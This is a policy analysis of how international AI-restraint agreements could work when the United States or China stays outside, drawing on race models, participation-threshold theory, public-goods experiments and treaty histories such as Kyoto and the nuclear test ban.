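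Climate models usually assume that countries' cuts are substitutes, so that when some cut emissions others emit more, or that outsiders don't react at all. When each extra tonne of pollution does more damage than the last, cuts by the coalition make an outsider's next tonne less harmful to itself, so the outsider emits more. Most AI race models assume that restraint by one country encourages restraint by others (complements), because a country has less to fear from a rival that is holding back. In the clearest version, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a state that believes its rival will not build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) does not build it either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the present rivalry. It contends that only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and warns that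 this could provoke Beijing into racing. McBride and Thierer expect the opposite response to restraint.

Some experimental evidence points to complements. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 people and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one, but raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. In the fullest statistical models, a rival's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round. Players who were behind also took more risks than those ahead, though this result was less robust.

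I would not lean on it heavily for predicting what a government will do.

Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed, including the one that players would be more careful when the maximum risk rose from 60 to 90 percent. They found the response to rivals in a later, exploratory analysis. The setback affected only the player who took the risk, so nobody could free-ride on a rival's caution. The experiment therefore left out the main reason to expect players to be less careful when their rivals are more careful.

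The outside power's motive matters most here. Restraint by the coalition removes part of that power's reason to race if it is afraid of losing, but improves its chances if it is racing to win. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that in a moderately hostile rivalry, the country that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A long pause by the leader could let it catch up.

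After a coalition visibly slows down, one could tell the two apart by how much the outside power spends on computing, how long it tests models and how soon it releases them. The speed of its progress is a poor guide, because a country that copies the leader slows down when the leader does, even if it doesn't want to. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind the leader gets about 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. That figure comes from the model's assumptions rather than measurement, but if it is even roughly right, a pause by the leader would slow its rival considerably without changing the rival's intentions.

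### What the AI race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the early reference point. It models teams that compete to build a powerful AI and can gain speed by skimping on safety. In the model, competitive pressure makes disaster more likely, and so does knowing too much about a rival's progress. The paper clearly influenced later models, most of which have two players and differ mainly in whose carelessness causes the catastrophe.

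In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume a weakest-link risk. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and if either accelerates, both suffer the same damage, even if the cautious country finishes first. Suppose finishing first is worth 10, finishing second is worth 2, and a cautious country has a one in four chance of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating alone then raises a country's expected prize by 2. If the shared damage is less than 2, both countries accelerate whatever the other does. If it is more than 2, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other chooses it too.

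But once one country accelerates, the other always does better by accelerating too, since the damage will happen anyway and caution only lowers its chance of winning. This depends on the weakest-link assumption. If the damage occurred only when an accelerating country won, a cautious country with these numbers would stay cautious against an accelerating rival as long as the damage was above 8.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the risk of catastrophe depend on the winner's conduct. In its model, a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that pauses and wins has none. If two countries are evenly matched, the winner gets everything and there is little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that a country will pause if its rival does, provided a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as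 winning is good. It will pause while its rival races only if a catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad. With twice as much uncertainty, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

In the model, a leader can also pause alone. In one example, uncertainty is at the lower level and the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both countries behave alike. If a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses, the country behind keeps racing, and neither would gain by changing course. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion", and it is the closest their model comes to an agreement that holds with a power outside.

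Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that a leader may hold back while its rival races. They model two firms, but think the results might apply to the United States and China. In their model, the danger depends on how far the most advanced system is ahead of safety research. When the danger is high enough, the leader stops at some point and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Two firms that are level may both pause. When the danger is low, both race. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

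*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which treats an AI agreement as a two-party game, gives a condition for both parties to stay in. Set the value of cooperating at 1. The agreement is stable if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first to defect wins < 1.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses a value of 1.5 for winning and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With these values, the agreement holds if a defector's chance of winning is below 74 percent. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to 56 percent. The same condition helps explain why a leading power might never join. With the original values, a country that expects an 80 percent chance of winning would refuse, but it would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 percent. The model assumes that defeat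 by a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, which probably makes cooperation look more attractive than it is.

None of these models has two states in an agreement and a third outside it, but the last condition gives some idea of how a third would affect the agreement. If a racing outsider reduced the value of cooperating from 1 to 0.8 and changed nothing else, the 74 percent limit would fall to 59 percent. An outside power could therefore break up an agreement between two others by making it worth less to both.

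Most research on larger numbers of competitors is about companies. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Firms may race even when they expect success to leave them worse off. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) takes the game that Fernández Domingos and Han used and extends it to more than two companies, but the companies compete separately and do not form a coalition. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder with more states, but leave that case to future work.

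### Whether a careful leader can offset a careless power

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, regards loss of control as a weakest-link risk, meaning that one incautious project outside the agreement could cause it even if every member is careful. The team also thinks a halt by the leading country alone would probably fail, because the second-place country would catch up and continue development.

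Yet the team does not conclude that every state must join. A coalition that controlled advanced chips could keep them from outsiders, watch for secret projects and, in extreme cases, sabotage those projects. A country without chips could then do little harm. But the team expects the United States and China to be in this coalition from early on. Its argument shows how an agreement might survive without a small state, but is much less informative about an agreement without either power.

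Others hope that a careful country could reach very capable AI first and use it to protect everyone from a careless country. Gan's model shows how much the risk depends on this. It covers the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe under two assumptions about what happens when the first country finishes.

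| | The first to finish ends the danger from both | Each country remains dangerous until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months, follower races | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Leader limits its own monthly risk, follower races | 97% | 99% |

If the first country to finish can end the danger, a 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces the risk almost as much as a joint pause of the same length, which leaves a 27 percent risk. But a leader acting alone loses the option of pausing for longer, because the follower would overtake it after a year. If finishing first does not end the danger, the leader's pause achieves very little.

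The last row shows how well-meant domestic rules can backfire. A monthly limit reduces the risk from the leader's own systems but slows the leader down late, when those systems are most powerful. The follower then catches up, leaving two very dangerous programmes instead of one.

Gan took the main inputs from another group's judgements, so the percentages are not forecasts. In the model, the follower also races at a fixed effort regardless of the leader's choices. The large difference between the two columns is more informative than any single number, and nobody knows which column is closer to the truth. To use its lead defensively, the leader would have to persuade or force a rival state not to finish its own system, and a rival with nuclear weapons might resist.

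Sharing safety research is a less drastic way to help. In the pessimistic column, the leader's 12-month pause leaves a 94 percent risk. If the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the risk falls to 47 percent. Members of an agreement could therefore reduce even a weakest-link risk by giving their safety methods to the power outside, if that power used them.

Most of these arguments assume that the careful side is ahead, which could be true of a coalition that included the United States but not China. A coalition without the United States would be behind, and slowing its own developers would do little to reduce dangers from the most advanced American systems. Its safety research and incident reports could still be useful to American companies.

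## Rules that delay an agreement until enough states have joined

A government that fears restraining itself while a rival carries on can ask for a *minimum participation threshold*, a rule that the agreement binds nobody until a set number, share or list of states has joined. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) cites a 2001 survey that found such thresholds in almost all environmental treaties. The choice of threshold matters for AI because it determines whether a power that stays outside also prevents the agreement from taking effect for everyone else.

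### How a threshold removes the option of free-riding

In the ten-state example, each state that exercises restraint loses 10 and gives every state, including itself, 3. Without a threshold, only four states join. If the treaty takes effect only when all ten ratify it, a state that stays out no longer gets 27 from the other nine's restraint, because the treaty would not bind them and they would not exercise restraint. It gets 20 if it joins and 0 if it refuses, so all ten join.

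Each of the ten is then a *pivotal state*, meaning the others cannot meet the threshold without it. A lower threshold works the same way, but only for the number of states it requires. If the treaty needs seven, seven join and get 11 each, while the three outsiders get 21 each. That treaty can take effect even if three states refuse to join, whereas a single refusal blocks a treaty that needs all ten.

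A threshold also protects states that join early. In the previous section, a competitive loss of 10 per member meant that restraint left members better off only in a coalition of at least seven. A state that restrained itself with three others would end up 8 worse off. If the treaty binds nobody until seven have joined, a government can ratify early without risking that loss. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) similarly describes thresholds as a response to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate. For AI, the risk of acting with too few others may matter more than free-riding, since the first countries to slow down would worry mainly about those that had not.

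The threat to abandon the treaty is hard to believe. If one state out of ten refuses, the other nine would gain 17 each by going ahead without it, so they have good reason to drop the rule and sign a new treaty that needs only nine. A state that expects this will refuse, and so will the next one. If the others lower the threshold after every refusal, membership may fall back to four. If states are farsighted, the decline can stop at eight.

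Whether a threshold helps therefore depends on when the outside power reveals its position. If it refuses before the others settle the text, they can set the threshold at nine and get 17 each. If it signs but then refuses to ratify, the others have to renegotiate or wait.

Negotiators choose the threshold themselves, so it is unclear why a state that hopes to free-ride would accept a high one. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) models this choice as a three-stage game in which states first agree unanimously on a threshold, then decide whether to join, and then choose their policies. In the version published in 2009, the states choose a threshold that matters, although it may require only some of them to join.

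The ten-state example gives one reason why states would choose a high threshold. An outsider gets 12 when four states join and 24 when eight do, so even a state that plans to stay out prefers a high threshold, provided the others meet it. A state that does not yet know whether it will join expects 8 under a threshold of four, 14 under seven and 20 under ten. All ten states would therefore vote for a threshold of ten, as long as no state is certain to refuse.

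Choosing a threshold is more complicated when states differ in size, because it can be based on total contributions instead of the number of members. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, study how unequal countries choose a threshold of either kind. Suppose one power's restraint is worth 9 to every state, and the restraint of each of nine other states is worth 3. If the treaty requires nine states, the power can stay out and still gain 27 from the others' restraint. If the treaty requires restraint worth 30 in total, the other nine cannot meet the threshold without the power. It then has a net gain of at least 20 if it joins and gets nothing if it refuses.

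A threshold based on contributions can thus bring in a power that stayed out to free-ride. A power that rejects the treaty because it wants to win a race or thinks the risk is imaginary would still refuse, and the other nine would each lose the 17 they could have gained by going ahead without it. Even a willing power could ask for favours, since everyone else's gain would depend on its signature.

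### What people do when somebody stays out

According to theory, a group that can gain by going ahead without a free-rider should do so. Real people often refuse.

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, put 88 people into groups of four for 20 rounds. Each player had 20 points per round and said whether they were willing to commit all of them to a common fund that returned points to all four players. The willing players then learned how many they were and voted on whether to go ahead, which required a unanimous vote. Each point in the fund returned 0.4 points to every player in one version and 0.65 in the other, so contributors needed a group of at least three to profit in the first version and at least two in the second.

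In the more generous version, three willing players would have earned about 38 points each by committing, compared with 20 if nobody contributed, while the player who stayed out would have earned 59. The three turned this down 63 percent of the time. When all four were willing, they went ahead 91 percent of the time. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unequal outcomes, and compare them to the debate over Kyoto after the United States rejected it. Australian environment minister Robert Hill said in 2001 that he did not think "the Kyoto Protocol will succeed without the United States". Australia stayed out until 2007.

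Two other experiments used thresholds closer to those in treaties. Gerber and colleagues had 196 students in Hamburg play in groups of four under three rules. The first required all four to join, and the second required only three. Under the third, all four were needed at first, but if that failed, the players got a second chance in which three were enough.

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, let groups of six vote on their own threshold before deciding whether to join. In half the groups every contribution helped, while in the other half contributions beyond the third added nothing, so the best outcome was for three people to contribute and three to free-ride.

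| Experiment | Group size | Rule | How often a coalition formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosfeld and colleagues | 4 | Three willing, and all three must agree | 23% or 37% |
| Kosfeld and colleagues | 4 | Four willing, and all four must agree | 69% or 91% |
| Gerber and colleagues | 4 | All must join | 57% |
| Gerber and colleagues | 4 | Three are enough | 44% |
| Gerber and colleagues | 4 | All asked first, then three are enough | 53% |
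| McEvoy and colleagues | 6 | Group votes on threshold, all six useful | 85% |
| McEvoy and colleagues | 6 | Group votes on threshold, only three useful | 48% |

(Where the table gives two figures for Kosfeld and colleagues, the second is for the more generous version.)

Lowering the threshold did not produce more coalitions in either experiment. In the Hamburg experiment, the differences in the number of coalitions were not statistically significant, but players contributed clearly less when three were enough, averaging 9.3 points out of 20 compared with 13.6 when all had to join. When every contribution helped, the groups of six mostly chose the strictest threshold, and all six then joined 95 percent of the time.

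When only three members were useful, groups that chose a threshold of three met it less than half the time. Some players who had voted for that threshold then refused to be one of the three. If the coalition formed, each member would earn 13.5 and each free-rider 23.5. If it failed, everyone earned 10, so a player whose refusal made it fail gave up 3.5. *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2016) later varied the gap between free-riders' and members' earnings while keeping the threshold fixed, and found that coalitions formed less often when the gap was larger.

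Higher thresholds do not always work better. McEvoy and Stranlund mention two experiments from the 1980s in which groups of seven succeeded less often when they needed five contributors than when they needed three. One likely reason for the difference is that the groups of six could watch one another's votes and decisions on a screen as they happened. Governments can also see one another's decisions, since ratifications are public and usually come one at a time.

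Under the last rule in the Hamburg experiment, players knew that the demand for all four to join would be relaxed if it failed, so this rule is the best test of a threat that nobody believes. All four joined in 35 percent of rounds, compared with 57 percent when the demand was final. Three-member coalitions formed in another 18 percent, which made up most of the difference. Announcing a fallback therefore led to fewer full coalitions but did not clearly reduce cooperation overall.

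Another way to attract members is to ask less of them. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that few players joined coalitions that required members to do everything in their joint interest. According to Gerber and colleagues' summary of the results, less demanding coalitions did no better overall.

All these groups were small, and larger groups form coalitions less often. *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld) repeated the voting experiment in 2020 with 308 students in groups of four, eight and twelve. The payments were set so that half the group was always enough for a coalition to profit. Coalitions formed in 39 percent of rounds in groups of four, 15 percent in groups of eight and 11 percent in groups of twelve.

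About a fifth of the players voted against every nearly complete coalition, even though they almost always accepted a complete one. Since a single "no" vote could block a coalition, larger groups were more likely to fail. Of the groups of four that faced such a vote, 42 percent contained at least one of these players, compared with 90 percent of the groups of twelve.

Rejecting a nearly complete coalition can be a sensible tactic in a repeated game, because it may shame or frighten the missing player into joining. In groups of four, the missing player joined in the next round 45 percent of the time after such a rejection. In the larger groups, where people most needed the tactic to work, the missing player joined only 28 percent of the time.

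These results suggest that some governments would rather have no AI agreement than one that lets the United States or China free-ride, but it is impossible to say how many. A student gives up a few euros to make a point about fairness, whereas a government would be giving up some of its citizens' safety. The missing player in these games was also a free-rider who could change their mind at any moment, not a power with strategic reasons for refusing. The voting rule in two of the experiments is much harsher than that of an ordinary treaty, which a state can decline to join without stopping the rest, and is closer to the consensus rule in Geneva.

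### Kyoto's share of emissions

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 parties had joined, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Countries responsible for up to 45 percent could therefore stay out. The United States accounted for about 36 percent of those emissions and Russia for about 17 percent, so neither could block the treaty alone, but together they could.

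When President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, it could lose only nine more percentage points and still take effect. Russia then became the only remaining state that could block the treaty alone, although Japan came close with just under nine percent.

Russia's target under the Kyoto Protocol was already easy to meet. It had promised to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, and they had fallen by about a third after Soviet industry collapsed, which left it with spare allowances to sell. At Marrakesh in November 2001, the other parties nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests, to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. Japan and Canada had won generous forest credits a few months earlier. In May 2004, the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and Vladimir Putin said the same day that Russia would speed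 up ratification. Russia ratified the protocol that autumn, and it took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

It is hard to know how much of this Russia would have obtained anyway. The EU had its own reasons for wanting Russia in the World Trade Organization, and the American refusal had also hurt Russia by removing the largest likely buyer of its allowances. Still, the sequence fits the theory well. The members kept going after the United States left, but the threshold gave Russia, the next largest emitter, bargaining power. The members' concessions included forest credits, which allowed industrialised countries to meet their targets with smaller cuts, so the protocol survived but did less to reduce emissions.

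If a similar rule for AI required states with 55 percent of the world's computing power to join, the American share is so large that the agreement could not enter into force without the United States, even if China and every other state joined.

### The test ban's list of names

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its negotiators did not want it to take effect without the states that could build a bomb, so they required 44 listed countries to ratify it first. All 44 had taken part in the negotiations and possessed nuclear reactors.

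Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. At the end of 2025, nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed without ratifying, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying this put it on the same footing as the United States. More than 170 other countries have ratified the ban, but none of the nine has to join, and any one of them can keep it from taking effect by not ratifying.

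India never agreed to be on the list. It objected to the clause during the negotiations and blocked the text in Geneva. The treaty's supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote, but the vote could not make India ratify it. Two years later, India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons.

In the ten-state example, a threshold of ten was a problem because nobody would believe the threat to abandon the treaty. With the test-ban treaty, the problem is that the threat is believable, because members cannot amend the list of states that must join until the treaty is in force. The treaty has not taken effect since it opened for signature in 1996.

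The nuclear test ban has been of some use even before taking effect. North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025, and the treaty's provisional organisation runs a worldwide network of sensors that detects explosions. But several nuclear powers had stopped testing before the treaty opened for signature. Until it takes effect, they can resume testing without breaching it as parties, and members cannot demand an inspection on another country's territory. The lack of inspections would be a serious gap in an AI agreement, because training a dangerous model produces no seismic waves for sensors in other countries to detect.

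A rule that requires specific states to join can work when those states want the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could not take effect until the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had joined. It took effect in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. The three named powers had led the work on the treaty, and it allowed them to keep their nuclear weapons. France and China also had nuclear weapons, but the treaty did not require them to join before it took effect, and they did not do so until 1992. If it had required them too, it might have taken more than twenty years to take effect.

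### The Council of Europe convention's five ratifications

The Council of Europe's convention on AI takes effect about three months after any five signatories have ratified it, as long as at least three of them are member states of the Council, a human rights organisation of 46 countries. No particular state has to ratify, so the absence of the United States or China cannot delay it.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is still not in force. On 23 October 2026, more than two years after it opened for signature, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The EU counts towards the five ratifications required but is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention needs four more, at least three of them from member states.

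The requirement for three ratifications from Council of Europe member states is harder to meet than it sounds, because none of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. The Council lists all G7 members as signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU. That leaves 19 other member states that could supply the three ratifications, and 15 of them have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

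The leading powers cannot legally hold up the convention, because its low threshold can be met without them. Some governments may be waiting to see what Washington does, but outside observers could not distinguish this from slow parliaments or a lack of urgency. The low threshold also gives no state a reason to hurry, since no state's ratification can bring the convention into force until four others have ratified.

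A low threshold also guarantees very little. If Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay followed the EU in joining, the convention would take effect with hardly any frontier developers beyond those the EU already regulates. Parties can choose how to deal with private companies. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to them through its existing AI Act, and Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly. Ukraine has said only that it will take "other appropriate measures". The convention is mainly about human rights and democracy rather than catastrophic risks, so it is more useful as evidence of how fast states ratify than as a model for controlling frontier AI.

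| Agreement | What it needs to take effect | Who could block it alone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 named powers and 40 others | Each of the 3 | In force within two years |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties and 55% of listed emissions | Nobody at first, Russia after the US refusal | In force after seven years |
| Test-ban treaty | 44 named states | Each of the 44 | Not in force after 30 years |
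| Council of Europe AI convention | 5 ratifications, 3 from member states | Nobody | Not in force, 1 ratification by October 2026 |

No one kind of rule has proved better than the others. Two treaties that required named states to join had opposite outcomes, and the easiest threshold in the table has not yet been met. Whether the named powers wanted the treaty seems to explain the outcomes better than the form of the rule does.

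### A threshold that middle powers could reach

Some proposed AI agreements are designed to start without the leading powers. Under one plan, middle powers (countries too weak to compete in the AI race) would form a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. The agreement would take effect once its signatories had 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, no country would have to face the consequences of antagonising a superpower. Afterwards, members would use trade restrictions and other sanctions to press outsiders to join.

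The table shows who could reach that threshold. It uses approximate figures for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates, and counts the EU as a single signatory.

| Signatories | World GDP | World population | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same six with Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa | 35% | 21% | Yes |
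| India, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia | 20% | 29% | Only just |

The EU and India could bring the agreement into force by themselves. The rich democracies that usually lead on AI safety could not, even if all of them signed, because their combined population is too small. Without India they would need several large developing countries, and without the EU they would need almost every other sizeable economy on the list. Either India or the EU could make the threshold very hard to reach by staying out, though neither could block the agreement alone. The population requirement therefore gives India and other developing countries a say that they would not have under a rule based on GDP or computing power.

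Neither the United States nor China could block this agreement by staying out, because the threshold is based on the members' share of GDP. That share is a reasonable guide to how much pressure the members could put on an outsider that wanted to sell to them, but a poor guide to how much dangerous AI work they could stop at home. If both powers stayed out, the members' own restraint would do little to limit frontier AI development when the agreement took effect.

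The plan justifies 20 percent as high enough to put meaningful pressure on a superpower and low enough to reach without one. That is a judgement, and nobody has calculated how large the membership must be before joining leaves a state better off. In the ten-state example, a threshold of two would be worse than none, since two states that restrained themselves would each lose 4. The 20 percent threshold might prove too low if the EU and India faced American retaliation by themselves.

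### A treaty that waits for danger

A threshold can also depend on events. In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would apply strict oversight only to AI development above a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the models and the developers' security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

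This approach is attractive because governments do not have to agree today on how dangerous AI is. A government that expects no catastrophe can sign in the belief that the most burdensome duties will never apply, even if others sign because they expect a catastrophe to bring those duties into force. The trigger would place no burden on most countries, since they have no companies that train models of that size.

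The trigger does less to prevent free-riding. If all ten states in the example sign while restraint seems pointless, and the danger then becomes clear, they are back in the original game with the same temptation to leave. A state that expects to win the race has even more reason to leave. The trigger postpones the decision about whether to comply until the point when states would give up the most by complying. The treaty would also need an entry threshold or penalties for leaving.

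The trigger could cause disputes. A limit on computing power is relatively easy to define, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount, so a fixed limit would gradually miss dangerous models. A judgement about risk would adapt better, but a government with a leading company could always contest it. An outside power also has not promised to do anything when the trigger is met. If the first model to meet it is American and the United States has not signed, the members would be warned but would have no right under the treaty to stop the model.

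### Protection and veto

A treaty that cannot take effect until the United States and China join protects every other signatory from being bound while those two are not. This requirement would make sense for duties that are worthless or harmful without them, such as a halt in frontier development or a limit on autonomous weapons that one of them might use against a member. The other signatories lose little by waiting, because they would not want to be bound by such duties until both countries had joined.

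The drawback of requiring named powers to join is that each can permanently block the agreement by doing nothing. It does not have to defend its refusal or even attend the talks. Each can also point to the other's failure to join, as Russia did when it withdrew its ratification of the test ban because the United States had not ratified it. If the United States is a named power, 34 senators could prevent the treaty from taking effect even between Japan and Brazil, because the Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote.

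An AI agreement could give the United States and China a veto over new rules or inspections without making their membership a condition for everyone else's. Macé and Treibich (2017) find in *Optimal Voting Rules under Participation Constraints* that when a voluntary international union cannot enforce its decisions, giving some members a veto may make it easier to keep them cooperating. In an AI agreement, such a veto would weaken later decisions, but only if the two powers joined.

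Negotiators can also have different duties take effect at different times. States could start reporting accidents and sharing safety research once a handful had ratified, because that work is useful whoever stays out. The more burdensome limits on development could wait until a power named in the agreement had accepted them. The EU tried something similar with its climate target for 2020. It promised to cut emissions 20 percent from 1990 levels whatever others did, and 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable commitments. It judged that they had not, and kept the target at 20 percent.

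## When restricted work moves to states outside

European industry groups opposed the 30 percent target partly because they expected factories to move to countries without limits. *Displacement*, which climate economists call leakage, is the movement of restricted activity from members to states outside. It can defeat an agreement even if every member complies. In the ten-state example, the outside power's activity stayed the same whatever the members did, but with displacement it increases because members cut back.

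Suppose the members of an AI agreement limit the training of very large models. Customers still want such models, so companies in an outside power can raise their prices or win customers that the members' companies can no longer serve. The outside companies expand, and some researchers leave the member states to join them. The members lose income and tax revenue, while companies worldwide still train almost as many dangerous models as before. Politicians who defended these losses as necessary for safety can then show little improvement in safety, and support for the agreement falls.

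The *displacement rate* is the increase in restricted work among outsiders that the restriction causes, divided by the reduction among members. If members cut their large training runs from 100 a year to 60 and this causes outsiders to increase theirs from 50 to 60, the rate is 10 divided by 40, or 25 percent. The world total falls by 30 instead of 40. At a rate of 100 percent, the world total would not fall.

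This rate is easy to get wrong. If the outsiders would have grown to 56 runs anyway, the restriction caused only four of the extra ten, and the rate is 10 percent. The rate also doesn't account for how dangerous each run is. If outsiders take four times as much risk per run, their ten extra runs cancel the whole benefit of the members' 40 fewer. The rate can even be negative if outsiders respond to the members' restraint by holding back too, which is an assumption in most AI race models.

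In the ten-state example, a state that restrains itself loses 10, and every state gains 3. The gain is smaller if some of the restricted work moves to states outside the agreement. The table assumes that one power stays outside and that the displacement rate is the same whatever the size of the coalition. In practice, the rate should fall as the coalition grows, because the work has fewer places to go.

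| Displacement rate | What each member's restraint is worth to every state | Members needed | Each member ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 0.9 | No coalition pays | – |

The nine willing states break even at a displacement rate of about 63 percent. Displacement also compounds competitive loss. Either a competitive loss of 4 per member or a displacement rate of 25 percent raises the number of members needed from four to five, but the two together raise it to seven.

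### Kyoto without the United States

The Kyoto Protocol set industrialised countries a joint target of 5.2 percent below 1990 emissions, a figure that still included the United States (Felbermayr, 2018). Only nine of the 36 countries that kept their limits through the first period needed credits from elsewhere to meet them. The Soviet industrial collapse and the 2008 financial crisis had made the limits easier to meet, so compliance alone does not show that the treaty changed anything.

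Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, tried to isolate the Kyoto Protocol's effect. They compared 27 countries that accepted limits with 13 that did not, before and after most of them ratified. For each country they calculated the carbon dioxide it emitted at home and its *carbon footprint*, which adds the emissions behind its imports and subtracts those behind its exports. Countries that expected their emissions to fall may have been more willing to accept limits, which would make the treaty look more effective than it was. To correct for this, Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court, which tends to go with accepting Kyoto limits but should have no effect of its own on emissions.

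The paper found that Kyoto reduced members' domestic emissions by about 7 percent compared with what they would have been without it. Members' carbon footprints, which include emissions from making the goods they import, did not fall and may have risen. Net carbon imports rose by 17 percentage points as a share of domestic emissions. Taken literally, these results imply a displacement rate of at least 100 percent, meaning that emissions from imported goods offset all of the domestic reduction. A simulation the paper cites had put the rate between 15 and just over 25 percent, depending on the carbon tax.

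There are good reasons to doubt so high a figure. The data end in 2007, a year before the limits applied. China joined the World Trade Organization just as countries were ratifying Kyoto, and its exports then grew fast. If its exports to Europe grew faster than its exports elsewhere for unrelated reasons, the method would wrongly attribute the difference to Kyoto. Leaving China out of the 40 countries hardly changes the result, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the other countries' imports from China remain in the data. In a separate study of trade between pairs of countries, Aichele and Felbermayr found that limits raised the carbon in members' imports from countries without limits by about 8 percent, which supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

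Researchers also disagree about whether the Kyoto Protocol reduced emissions in the countries that accepted limits. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, estimated what industrialised countries would have emitted without the treaty, and their actual emissions were about 7 percent below that estimate, according to Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*. Almer and Winkler, in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, used a related method and found very little evidence of any reduction among the major emitters with limits. Neither result shows whether emissions moved to countries without limits, because both cover only emissions inside the countries that accepted them.

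The American refusal to ratify Kyoto probably explains little of the displacement. China and India had ratified it but, as developing countries, had no limits under it. In 2007 China's net exports of carbon were about 30 percent of its domestic emissions. European factories could have moved there whether or not the United States had ratified. American ratification would have made the United States less attractive as a destination, but it would also have given American factories a reason to move to China. Compliance also became cheaper for countries such as Japan because the United States was not buying credits.

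Fear of displacement helps to explain why the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited industrialised countries without also limiting developing ones, and the sponsors warned that jobs would move abroad.

It is harder to say how far the American absence caused the later exits. Canada had promised to cut emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but they were about 17 percent above it when the country announced its withdrawal in December 2011. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that Kyoto could not work without the United States and China, and that staying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Canada trades mostly with the United States, so it had reason to worry about competition. But successive governments had done little to meet the target while oil production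 in Alberta grew, and being so far behind gave Canada a strong reason to leave regardless of what the United States did.

Japan announced in December 2010 that it would not accept an emissions target for the Kyoto Protocol's second period, from 2013 to 2020. It wanted one treaty that covered both the United States and China. Russia also refused a new target, though both countries remained parties to the protocol. American membership would have met only half of Japan's objection, since China would still have had no limits. The countries that accepted second-period targets produced only about 15 percent of world emissions. The amendment containing their targets took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period.

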